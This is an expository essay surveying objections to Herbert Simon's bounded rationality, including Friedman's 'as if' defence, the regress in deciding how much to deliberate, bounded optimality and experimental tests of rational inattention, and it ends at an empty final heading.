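# Objections to bounded rationality: Friedman's "as if" defence, the optimization regress and rational inattention

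## Satisficing and Friedman's claim that people act as if they maximize

Bounded rationality is the idea that people decide with limited knowledge, time and powers of calculation, and that a theory of decision should start from those limits. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, gave the idea its best-known form. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the "economic man" of standard theory, who has a clear and nearly complete view of his circumstances, has stable preferences, and can work out which option serves them best.

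In formal models, economic man usually maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of P(s) × V(s) over every outcome s, where P(s) is the outcome's probability and V(s) is its utility. A gamble with an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximizer takes it over a certain 4. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can do, such computations in any complex choice. He estimated that, from the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each side.

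Simon's alternative is satisficing, which means searching through options and taking the first that meets a preset standard, the aspiration level. For example, a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable would take an offer of $16,000 and stop searching. He would prefer $25,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. Simon (1978) explained in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

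Satisficing is a claim about how people choose, and it leaves open which choices result. A seller whose aspiration level happens to equal the best possible cut-off accepts the same offers as one who calculated it. Simon granted that adaptive aspiration levels might, in the long run, match optimal choice once the cost of search is included. The main objections to him start from this difference between process and result. One is that people act as if they maximized, however they actually think. Another is that satisficing is maximization once the theorist counts deliberation cost, the time and effort of working out what to do. The "as if" objection is older, since the economist Milton Friedman published it two years before Simon's paper.

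### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a theory should be judged by its predictions about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. The predictions can be about the past, such as a claim about what happened in 1906, if nobody has yet checked them. He held that an important theory explains much by little, so it has to leave out nearly everything, and its assumptions will be false as descriptions. Friedman had in mind critics who had asked businessmen how they reached their decisions and concluded that the theory of the firm was wrong. He compared this to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

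Friedman then needed to show that a maximizing hypothesis can predict well where nobody maximizes. His example was the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree is positioned as if it had sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of the tree, and less so, or not at all, where something shades that side. The prediction matches observation. Leaves do not seek anything, but they grow where the sun reaches them, and this passive growth produces the same pattern as deliberate choice would.

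Friedman's other example, which he had used earlier with the statistician Leonard Savage, is an expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle by eye and calculates very quickly. Nobody believes that he does all this, but the hypothesis is credible because a player who could not somehow reach the same results would not be an expert.

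Friedman thought it a short step from there to the claim that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and carried every activity to the point where the last unit brought in just what it cost. Managers may in fact follow habit or chance, but a firm whose habits happen to coincide with maximization prospers and expands, while one whose habits do not loses resources and survives only with outside money. This is a selection argument, which holds that competition, biological evolution or, in recent versions, the training of an AI system removes whatever fails to maximize. Friedman gave even more weight to the hypothesis's record in use. He wrote that economists had applied it to countless problems without seeing its implications contradicted, though he conceded that this evidence was extremely hard to document.

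Friedman also limited his own argument. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance that a body falls in a vacuum in time t. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather does not, and neither does a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air up there is thinner. Friedman concluded that a statement of where the formula works, and with how much error, is part of the hypothesis itself. By that standard, "firms act as if they maximized" is incomplete. Friedman said he did not know the circumstances in which the hypothesis about the leaves holds, and for firms he offered only "a wide range of circumstances".

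### Do the assumptions need checking?

Simon answered Friedman at the American Economic Association's 1962 meetings. His comment appeared as Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, and a later anthology reprinted it as *Testability and Approximation*. He broke the theory of the firm into three propositions:

- X: businessmen want to maximize profits.
- Y: businessmen can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable course.
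- Z: prices and quantities in the market are at the levels that maximize firms' profits.

Friedman held that a theory may falsely assume that businessmen want to maximize profits and that they can and do calculate how, so long as market prices and quantities are in fact at profit-maximizing levels. Simon called this the "principle of unreality". His most interesting objection is that nobody has ever observed that prices and quantities are at those levels. To check, an investigator would have to know the profit-maximizing position, and he is no better placed to discover it than the firm is. The argument that competition lets only maximizers survive has the same defect, since nobody can identify the maximizers among the survivors. Researchers can, however, observe how businessmen make decisions. "But we do have microscopes," as Simon put it in his 1978 lecture. He thought the evidence researchers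 had gathered weighed overwhelmingly against the assumption that businessmen can and do make the necessary calculations. He proposed replacing both assumptions with true ones and building the theory of markets on those.

Friedman can fairly answer part of this objection. He does not need to know whether a firm is exactly at its optimum, because the theory also makes testable predictions about changes, for instance that people buy less of a good when its price rises. But very different rules of behaviour predict the same changes. Simon cited Gary Becker, a firm supporter of the maximizing view, who showed in 1962 that demand curves slope down largely because prices change what people can afford. For example, if shoppers with $100 each spend a random share of it on bread, anything from none to all, they spend $50 on average. That buys 50 loaves at $1 each but only 25 at $2, so demand falls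 as the price rises even though no shopper is maximizing.

Simon made the same argument about several other regularities. For example, the pay of top executives grows with the logarithm of company size. Economists needed special assumptions about how managerial ability is distributed to derive this from profit maximization, but the pattern also follows from a single custom that fixes the ratio between a manager's salary and those of his immediate subordinates. Simon knew of no aggregate fact that required maximization to explain it, though he admitted that a conclusive case would take a far longer review than his.

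*Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk 1996), a survey of the dispute, gives two reasons to doubt the track record that Friedman relied on. Economists tend to test a maximizing model against the hypothesis of no effect, when they should test it against a rival theory. They can also choose the utility function after seeing the data. Conlisk's example is Michael Grossman's model of health, which Becker credited with predicting various correlations between health and economic variables, although Grossman himself had noted that variants of the model could rationalize any correlation.

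Simon accepted idealized assumptions, such as the perfect vacuum in physics. He proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation", which holds that if real conditions come close enough to the assumptions of an idealized theory, its conclusions will be roughly right. Friedman had already argued against judging theories this way. In his view, the vacuum assumption counts as false for a feather because the formula for falling bodies fails there, so we learn where a theory works by trying it rather than by inspecting its assumptions.

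Friedman's view that only a theory's predictions matter is hard to accept when someone wants to use the theory in a new setting. In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) compared Friedman to a used-car buyer who thinks a road test is the only evidence worth having, because a good car is one that drives well. The buyer would be right if a road test could cover the car's whole future. But it covers only a few miles, so a mechanic who opens the hood can tell the buyer something useful, especially when the car will face unfamiliar conditions or has just broken down. The same is true of theories, because people need them most where nobody has yet checked their predictions. Hausman agreed with Friedman that some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, but people have to look under the hood to learn which ones do.

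### The expert and the beginner

Conlisk instead accepted the logic of "as if" and asked whether people do in fact act as if they were unboundedly rational, always choosing the best option as though thinking took no effort. Sometimes they do. In a common-value auction, where the item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, bidders tend to overbid, and the winner regrets it. But Conlisk reports an experiment in which this "winner's curse" disappeared once people had substantial experience of the same auction.

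People often do not act as if they maximize. In many experiments, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, let sunk costs sway them or misjudge probabilities. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar, and most in each group refused to swap for the other item. Stronger incentives and more practice reduce such errors, but usually only in part. Where people do not act as if they maximize, Friedman's own reasoning supports studying bounded rationality.

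The usual reply is that people learn. They may start with crude rules but reach the optimum through practice, so economists can save time by assuming the optimum from the start. Conlisk thought that this argument can also count against assuming the optimum, because learning needs favourable conditions: rewards, many chances to practise, attempts that take little deliberation, good feedback, stable circumstances and a simple problem. Without these conditions, there is no reason to expect people to reach the optimum.

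His best illustration replaces Friedman's expert billiard player with a beginner taking a first shot in poor light, on a badly warped table that moves at random, while friends and relatives guide the cue. Is a young person planning a lifetime of work and saving more like the expert or the beginner? The young person can't rehearse the plan and gets no feedback until it is too late to use, and the world will change unpredictably in the meantime. Conlisk pointed out that some of the most important decisions in economics, such as lifetime saving and firms' choices about technology, are of this sort.

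Shoppers for large appliances fit the pattern. They tend to buy models with a low price and high energy use, although at plausible interest rates the saving does not make up for the higher bills later. Conlisk classed this evidence as "confounded" because such a test examines rationality together with other hypotheses, any of which might be false. Still, his list of conditions begins to separate decisions that are like the ball from those that are like the feather, which Friedman had not done.

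### What selection removes

The survival argument can hold even if individuals never learn, as long as something eliminates those who choose badly. Conlisk doubted that anything does this to ordinary people. He observed that newspapers report firms failing for lack of profits, but obituaries do not list suboptimization as a cause of death. Someone who shops wastefully has a lower standard of living but survives.

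A subtler version of this argument, the money pump, applies to individuals. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent with a sure loss. Suppose Ann prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. She has an apple, and a trickster offers her a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. She likes every trade, but she ends up with an apple and three cents less, and the cycle can be repeated. Many theorists have inferred that to survive, a person must have coherent preferences, meaning preferences that fit a single consistent ranking.

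Conlisk answers that people can protect themselves without reforming their preferences, by slamming the door or hanging up the phone. This works well enough against a trickster whom Ann can recognize. It would help her less if the losing trades were scattered among her everyday dealings with banks and shops, where she cannot just walk away. Conlisk himself claims only that the issue is one of circumstance and degree.

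Firms face harsher selection, but Simon noted that a firm needs only positive profits to stay in business, which is a much weaker requirement than maximum profits. Several economists have built formal models of when competition nevertheless leads firms to maximize. As Conlisk summarizes them, Sidney Winter showed in 1971 that competition may leave only firms that behave as if they optimized, but under strong conditions, and Ulrich Witt found in 1986 that firms converge to optimization in some circumstances and not in others. If deliberation costs a firm money, selection may even favour a cheap rule of thumb over an expensive calculation.

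Small errors are another problem for the selection argument. A profit curve is almost flat near its peak, so a firm that sets its price slightly wrong loses very little. If the loss grows with the square of the error, a 1 percent mistake costs a hundredth as much as a 10 percent mistake. Competition therefore puts almost no pressure on firms to correct small mistakes. Yet George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, whose 1985 work Conlisk describes, showed that such mistakes can have a large effect on the market as a whole when many agents err in the same direction. So selection may fail to remove the very errors that make the economist's prediction wrong.

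Some of the clearest counterexamples to the survival argument come from asset markets, where it should hold best because money moves quickly from bad traders to good ones. Conlisk describes a 1990 model by Bradford De Long and his colleagues in which boundedly rational traders who take on "too much" risk can earn higher returns than fully rational ones and come to dominate the market. The rational traders give up some return because they prefer safety, but dominance depends on wealth, not on how well traders satisfy their preferences.

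Saving habits can have a similar effect, as James Meade had shown in 1964. If one investor earns 10 percent a year and spends half of it, another who earns only 7 percent but spends none of it will eventually own most of the market. Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed this effect with modern methods in 1992 and concluded that "fit rules need not be rational" and that rational rules may not be fit. Selection in these models favours the growth of wealth, which an agent can fail to maximize while maximizing expected utility.

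### Efficient markets without maximizers

Friedman also argues that because the market ends up where maximizers would have taken it, its members may as well be maximizers. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested this inference directly. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices, they replaced the human traders with programs that made bids and offers at random. The programs had no goals or memory and could not learn. Their only constraint was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than the good's cost. This constraint was enough to raise allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders capture, to nearly 100 percent.

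Random bidding can be efficient partly because the constraint against trading at a loss rules out every harmful trade. If a good is worth $8 to a buyer and costs a seller $5, they can trade only at a price between the two, and the trade creates $3 of gain whatever the price. Efficiency can then suffer only if good trades fail to happen, or if the wrong people trade and crowd out better matches. An auction that runs long enough gives the random bidders many chances to find each other. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction.

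This result partly supports Friedman. The standard theory correctly predicts the market's efficiency even though its assumptions about traders are completely false, which is roughly what he said a good theory would do. But the prediction holds only for the market as a whole. No individual trader acts as if it maximized. A random bidder, for example, will pay $7.90 for something it could have bought for $5.10 by waiting a moment. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the market's efficiency that any of the traders were good at looking after their own interests.

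The mistake would matter as soon as the rules changed. Gode and Sunder's traders keep drawing fresh random prices, and a later paper, *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, examines what happens when they cannot. The budget constraint is then no longer enough to make the auction efficient. Learning, which slightly lowers efficiency in the original version, raises it sharply in the new one. Looking back on such simulations, Sunder's *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022) similarly distinguishes market outcomes that hardly depend on how clever the traders are from those that depend on it a good deal. An "as if" theory that fitted the original auction perfectly would not have predicted the difference between the two versions, because the change in the rules made the traders' actual methods of choosing matter.

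## The regress in deciding how much to think

The other main objection to Simon is that satisficing is only optimal search. Looking at options takes time and money, so a maximizer will not look at all of them, and a theorist can calculate when the maximizer should stop.

Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and that each further offer costs the seller $2,000 to obtain. He should keep looking as long as the expected gain from one more offer exceeds $2,000. His reservation price, R, is the lowest offer worth accepting. In thousands of dollars, the next offer exceeds R with probability (300 − R)/100, and by an average of (300 − R)/2 when it does. The expected gain is therefore (300 − R)²/200. Setting this equal to the cost of 2 gives R = 280. One offer in five is at least that high, so on average the seller pays for five offers, sells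 for $290,000 and keeps $280,000.

This seller searches just as a satisficer does, and differs only in where his standard came from. A seller who settles on $250,000 because it sounds like a decent price needs two offers on average, sells for an average of $275,000 and keeps $271,000. Calculating R is worth up to $9,000 to him, but he learns this only by calculating R. If he had guessed $270,000, he would have kept about $278,300, and the calculation would have been worth less than $1,700.

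The reservation price accounts for the cost of search but treats the calculation as free. Conlisk found it curious that economists had embraced the cost of gathering information while avoiding the cost of deliberation, since a decision needs both information and deliberation. He adapts the economists' argument that nobody leaves a $20 bill on the sidewalk. In his version, the bill is in one of hundreds of cracks, and a walker has to reason through complex clues to work out which. The walker may sensibly pass by. The house seller's $9,000 is hard to find in much the same way.

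The example also assumes that the seller knows the distribution of offers, which he rarely would. *Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions* (Florian Artinger, Gerd Gigerenzer and Perke Jacobs, 2022) distinguishes between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Satisficing usually does worse than the optimal rule under risk, but under uncertainty there may be no optimal rule to compare it with. Suppose the seller believes that offers go up to $300,000 when they actually stop at $270,000. If he holds out for $280,000, he never sells. The crude standard of $250,000 now brings him $253,000, within a few hundred dollars of the best that any cut-off could achieve. A maximizer can reply that the seller should assign probabilities to the possible distributions and update them with each offer. That calculation is much harder, though, and he would still need a source for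 the initial probabilities.

### One problem on top of another

The natural remedy is to add the cost of calculation to the problem. Conlisk writes P for the original problem, here the choice of a cut-off, and F for this operation, so F(P) is the problem of how much effort to spend on P. But solving F(P) also has a cost, which F(P) leaves out. F²(P) includes that cost but leaves out the cost of solving F²(P) itself. The series P, F(P), F²(P), ... has no last member, and this is the optimization regress.

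Conlisk found few authors who mentioned the regress, but some of them were eminent. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility theory, considered in 1954 whether to treat calculation as an act to be decided on, and suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". He returned to the difficulty in 1967 with the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the bettor to act on everything that follows from what he knows, so he must work out the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Sidney Winter suggested in 1975 that an optimization that takes account of its own costs may run into the logical difficulties of self-reference. Leif Johansen, writing in 1977 about how far to take an analysis, concluded that someone must at some point decide "on intuitive grounds".

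### How much thought is worth its cost

Conlisk nevertheless thought that economists could do useful work with the first two problems. In P, the agent chooses X to make a payoff Π(X) large, and X* is the best choice. He also has a rule of thumb, X₀, that costs him nothing. Conlisk's "deliberation technology" is a function that describes how effort T moves the actual choice, X(T), from X₀ towards X*. The movement is partly random, because an agent who could predict exactly where his thinking would lead would already know the answer. If a unit of effort costs C, then F(P) is the problem of choosing T to maximize

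E[Π(X(T))] − CT.

If thinking is free, the agent thinks without limit and reaches X*. If it is very expensive, he uses the rule of thumb. In between, he should think until the cost of another unit of effort equals its expected return.

Suppose that, for the seller who starts from $250,000, each hour of thought costs $1,000 and halves the amount by which he expects to fall short of the best result.

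| Hours of thought | Expected shortfall | Cost of thought | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| 1 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| 2 | $2,250 | $2,000 | $4,250 |
| 3 | $1,125 | $3,000 | $4,125 |
| 4 | $563 | $4,000 | $4,563 |

He should stop after three hours, although his cut-off will probably still be wrong. In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt called such a decision "optimally imperfect". They thought the conditions for one were easy to write down but, as Conlisk notes, they did not present a model, and few economists have since.

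Conlisk sorts models of choice into four classes, according to which problem the agent faces and whether he solves it optimally:

- **P, solved optimally.** This is unbounded rationality, and most economic models belong here. So does the seller who uses $280,000 and pays nothing to work it out.
- **P, handled by an adaptive rule.** Most models of bounded rationality are of this kind, including satisficing with a given aspiration level.
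- **F(P), solved optimally.** This is optimal imperfection. The agent chooses the best amount of thought, though not necessarily the best action.
- **F(P), handled by an adaptive rule.** The agent uses habit or trial and error to settle how long to think.

Conlisk's reason for stopping at F(P) is practical. It makes sense to ask what the best decision is and how hard someone should work to approximate it, but asking how hard he should work on deciding how hard to work seemed to Conlisk "overly convoluted". The table suggests a better reason. Thinking for an hour too little costs the seller $125, and an hour too much costs him about $440, whereas thinking for roughly the right time saves him almost $5,000. Little is at stake in F²(P), so the seller can handle it carelessly.

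That reason depends on returns diminishing steadily, which they often do not. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has a few hours overnight to improve the delivery routes of three fleets of trucks. With five hours of computation, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one fleet and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending them all on the third fleet, so a mistake of one hour in the time allowed matters a great deal.

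### Is the second problem any easier?

Conlisk raised a more damaging question about optimal imperfection. If someone cannot solve P, why should he be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated? To decide how long to think, the seller in the table needs to know that his rule of thumb costs him $9,000, and he cannot know that without the answer to P. If he had started from $270,000, his shortfall would have been less than $1,700, the first hour of thought would have recovered less than $850, and he should not have thought at all.

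Conitzer and Sandholm showed that metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to reason about, can itself be hard for a computer. The newspaper's problem of dividing its time is NP-complete, even if the company can predict exactly what each hour will save. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Deciding which possible actions to evaluate is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult, even when each evaluation takes a single simple step. A third problem is choosing a limited number of tests to identify the state of the world. For example, a robot at the edge of a floor must work out whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. This problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

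These results concern the worst cases of large problems. The newspaper's problem becomes easy if returns always diminish, and a seller choosing between one hour of thought and three faces a much simpler problem than a computer dividing its time among thousands of tasks. Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. Still, the results rule out assuming that F(P) is always the easy part. Conitzer and Sandholm also suggest further work on algorithms for "meta-metareasoning", which corresponds to solving F²(P).

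One defence of optimal imperfection is that people may learn how much to think, and the model describes the result of that learning. Conlisk found the conditions for this delicate. The person must face a series of problems that stay hard enough that thinking still takes effort, the best amount of thought must be the same each time, and he must actually converge on it. A professional buyer might meet these conditions, but someone who sells two houses in a lifetime will not. Conlisk defended optimal imperfection as a convenient compromise and an improvement on models that ignore deliberation cost.

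### Following the series to its end

A bolder response is to accept the whole series of decisions about how to decide. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) imagines an agent who can take either $100 or a payment that depends on a difficult calculation, for example nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the rule but does not know what it implies, so Lipman treats him as uncertain about the payment, even though the rule logically determines it.

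The agent now has more than two options, because he can also try to test the number. He may not know how long the test will take or whether his computer can do it, and there are ways to find that out too. Every new option brings new uncertainty, which brings further options. Lipman asks whether this growth ever stops at a fixed point, which here means a list of options that already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the list.

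Going through all the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is generally not enough to reach a fixed point. A procedure that uses one new computation from each level does not belong to any of them, so it appears only after all of them. Lipman collects the finite levels into a new level and continues from there, using the "transfinite" numbers with which mathematicians count beyond infinity. He proves that the series then always reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of his uncertainty the agent can learn about in one computation. The modeller, not the agent, works through the series to find a complete description of the agent's options. The agent just picks the option he perceives as best.

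Lipman concludes that a theorist can assume an optimal decision procedure without contradicting the claim that rationality is limited. The proof answers the charge of inconsistency, but only with a weak sense of maximization. Lipman assumes from the start that the agent takes the option he perceives as best, and he allows those perceptions to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". The seller who accepts $255,000 because it feels like enough, and to whom more thought feels pointless, is choosing optimally in this sense. So is almost anyone who does not act on a whim, and Simon could therefore have accepted Lipman's conclusion without changing his own view.

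All predictions then have to come from a theory of perceptions, which Lipman did not claim to provide. His proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not how to build it. He also points out that perceptions can depend on details that wouldn't matter to an ordinary maximizer. An agent with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but if the better one is moved to row 20,000, he may well choose the worse one.

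### Judging the program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) change what is optimized. They wanted a definition of rationality that computer scientists could use to design machines, and they objected to any standard that no machine could meet. A chess program that always finds the best move is of little use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Requiring the best possible sequence of computations before each move doesn't help either, because finding that sequence also takes time.

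Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs. Let M be a machine, **E** a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, **E**) the expected value of running program l on M in those environments. A bounded-optimal program has the highest V of all the programs M can run. Only finitely many programs fit into a given memory, so at least one must have the highest V. V already includes the effects of any delay, so no higher-level calculation is needed to account for the time spent thinking.

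One of their examples has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine must act after exactly 8 seconds, it should run the slowest one. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes before the deadline only 30 percent of the time and is worth 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25, and no other program does better. The designer has already worked out how long the machine should reason, so a machine that runs this program does not reason about that itself.

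Bounded optimality gives a clear standard that a real machine can meet, but it passes the problem to the designer, who must search an enormous set of programs and decide when to stop. He is better off than the house seller in one respect, because he searches only once and the program may then make millions of decisions. Even so, Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve beyond simple cases. They proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match any rival running on the original machine. Human beings have no designer, so learning or evolution would have to find the program, and the conditions that limit the selection argument apply to both.

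Bounded optimality also gives only limited support to the claim that satisficing is disguised maximization. The designer optimizes in choosing the program, but the best program need not contain a utility function or compare all its options. Russell and Subramanian themselves construct a general-purpose satisficing program, which tries better and better procedures until the quality of its answer reaches a given "aspiration level".

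### Stopping without deciding to stop

People do stop thinking, usually quite soon. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the philosophical problem to be what makes it rational to stop. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that the agent should at some level just satisfice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, replies that this does not end the regress, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it and an order in which to search, and can deliberate about all three.

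Psychologists who reject optimization altogether face the same difficulty. Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that people have a toolbox of heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. Aidan Feeney (2000) pointed out in *Simple heuristics: From one infinite regress to another?* that people must then select a heuristic, and that choosing how to select one can also start a regress. The problem arises in any theory that requires a prior choice of method for every choice of method.

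Lin's solution drops that requirement. Roughly, someone may stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions, even if he can't prove that stopping is optimal. This is plausible and fits the way people behave, but it does little to defend maximization, because "not obviously worse than thinking more" is a much weaker condition than "best". The seller who guessed $250,000 could easily meet it.

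Thorstad keeps the maximizing standard but applies it separately to actions and to ways of deliberating. An action is rational if no other available action has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility once its costs are counted. The two verdicts can differ. Accepting $255,000 was the wrong action for the seller, because continuing to search was worth more. But if working out the reservation price would have cost $10,000, relying on a rough standard was the right way to decide.

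Thorstad finds the same pattern in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Their way of reaching the answer is wrong, but their decision to trust a quick answer may have been rational, since checking every quick answer would waste a great deal of effort.

On this account, nobody has to solve the whole series before acting. Bounded agents face only the few levels at which they can make choices, and the problem at each level can have a solution even if nobody has solved the one above it. Thorstad adds that people may control their thinking largely through feelings that arise as they think, without forming any theory of their own reasoning. This is close to Johansen's "intuitive grounds". The account answers the objection that the regress makes rational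 action impossible, but whether people's feelings lead them to the best amount of thought is a question for experiments.

The regress therefore defeats the claim that optimization is the final basis of all behaviour. Wherever the series stops, the agent relies on something he did not optimize, such as a habit, a feeling or a program that someone else wrote. Lipman avoids this only by counting as optimal whatever the agent perceives as best. But theorists can still use optimization to model any one level. They can assume that people solve P where thinking takes little effort, or F(P) where people have had the chance to learn what thinking is worth, as the theory of rational inattention does for the choice of what to notice. Either assumption has to be tested for the particular group of people being studied. Likewise, "satisficing is only optimal search" is a hypothesis that may be true of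 some searches and false of others.

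## Rational inattention as a reply from the theory of optimization

Rational inattention is the theory that people choose what to notice by weighing the value of information against the attention it takes. Someone who holds it can accept most of what Simon observed about human limits and still treat people as maximizers, because their mistakes then result from a sensible decision not to look too closely. Simon himself supplied the premise, and *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a survey of the field, begins with his 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

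The economist Christopher Sims gave the idea its mathematical form in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He assumed that people's actions can respond to events only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so much information per second. This limit helps explain why prices and spending react slowly to news. Many later models replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the amount of information taken in, so people can take in more when more is at stake.

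### The price of noticing

The theory penalizes the use of information, so it needs a unit to measure it. Entropy measures a person's uncertainty, roughly as the average number of yes-or-no questions he would need to find out the state of the world if he chose them well. Mutual information is how much a signal reduces that uncertainty on average. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

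If each unit costs λ, the agent chooses how likely he is to take each action a in each state s so as to maximize

E[u(a, s)] − λ·I(a; s),

where u is the payoff and I is the mutual information between action and state. Signals drop out of the problem because nobody would pay to distinguish two signals that lead to the same action. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), proved that the chance of taking action a in state s is then proportional to

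P(a)·exp(u(a, s)/λ),

where P(a) is how often the agent chooses a overall. Better actions are more likely, and the advantage grows as information gets cheaper. Actions that looked promising from the start also get a boost, through P(a), which the agent has to work out as part of the same problem.

Suppose that every morning one of two roads is clear and the other is jammed, with equal odds. A driver gets a payoff of 1 on the clear road and 0 on the jammed one. If λ = 1, she should learn just enough to be right e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, of the time. That takes 0.11 nats of information, so she nets 0.62, against 0.5 for guessing. Finding out for certain would take 0.69 nats and leave her with 0.31. If λ falls to 0.5, she should be right 88 percent of the time.

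Her behaviour changes if the main road is clear more often than the back road. When the main road is clear on 60 percent of mornings, she takes it on 72 percent of them. She still chooses the clear road 73 percent of the time, but she does so on 87 percent of the mornings when the main road is clear and on only 52 percent of the mornings when the back road is clear. Once the main road is clear more than about 73 percent of the time, she stops paying attention and always takes it. This is the optimal policy for her, though an observer might put it down to habit.

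### What would refute the theory

Rational inattention predicts that people make mistakes, so mistakes alone cannot count against it. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) worked out which patterns of mistakes would contradict the theory. Their test uses data on how often a person takes each action in each state, and it does not assume any particular cost of information.

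It has two conditions. The first is that people make good use of whatever they have noticed. On the mornings when the driver takes the main road, that road must be at least as likely to be clear as the other one. The second is that she could not do better by moving her attention from one problem to another. Suppose she is right 80 percent of the time when the clear road is worth $5, but only 70 percent of the time when it is worth $50. Over one morning of each kind, she expects $39. If she had swapped the two levels of attention, she would have expected $43.50 for the same total cost of attention under any cost function, so no cost function can make her behaviour optimal.

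The mutual-information version is much easier to refute, because her accuracy at one reward determines λ, which then determines her accuracy at every other reward.

### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018) tested both versions in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed students screens of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their choices matched the number of red ones. The students had no time limit, so anyone could get the right answer by counting, and a few did. Each student faced the same problem 50 to 75 times.

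The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. In one version, 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal odds. Option A paid 50 points for certain, and option B paid 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. Knowing the number was worth only 2.5 points on average, so it made sense to take A without counting. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This raised the average value of knowing the number to 27.5 points, and a student who counted 51 would choose B. Across four versions with slightly different payoffs, when there were 51 red balls, the 28 students chose B 28 percent of the time before C was added and 56 percent afterwards. If people's attention were fixed and their choices merely noisy, adding C could only have drawn choices away from B.

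In the second experiment, 52 students had to say which of the two numbers was on the screen, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Each point gave a 1 percent chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose with the reward, from 67 to 75 percent. This rise counts against a fixed capacity of the kind Sims assumed, since people with a fixed capacity cannot take in more when the reward rises. Of the students, 81 percent did not significantly violate either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) have since derived the first general test for models with fixed limits.

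The same results are evidence against the mutual-information model, which predicts that someone who is right 67 percent of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99.99 percent of the time for 95. Averages can mislead, because if students have different information costs, their average accuracy rises more slowly with the reward than any one student's would. But Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, it rose significantly too slowly for the model, and in only 8 did it rise too fast.

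A third experiment, with 54 students, varied the odds as in the example of the two roads. Students whose accuracy at equal odds was lower than the new probability of the likelier answer should have stopped looking and always chosen that answer. Only about 30 percent of them did, compared with 0 to 13 percent of the students who should have kept looking.

In the last experiment, 23 students judged whether there were more than 50 red balls. The model predicts as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51, because mutual information depends on the probabilities of the states and not on how alike they look. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball that moved the count further from the middle.

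Dean and Neligh's published article (2023) reports the same overall result, that people adjust their attention to incentives as the general theory predicts, but not in the way that mutual information requires. In 2025, researchers at UNSW and Ohio State University registered an experiment, *Costly Information Revealed by Beliefs*, as "a more direct test" of these models. It was still running in April 2026.

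### Can the theory fit anything?

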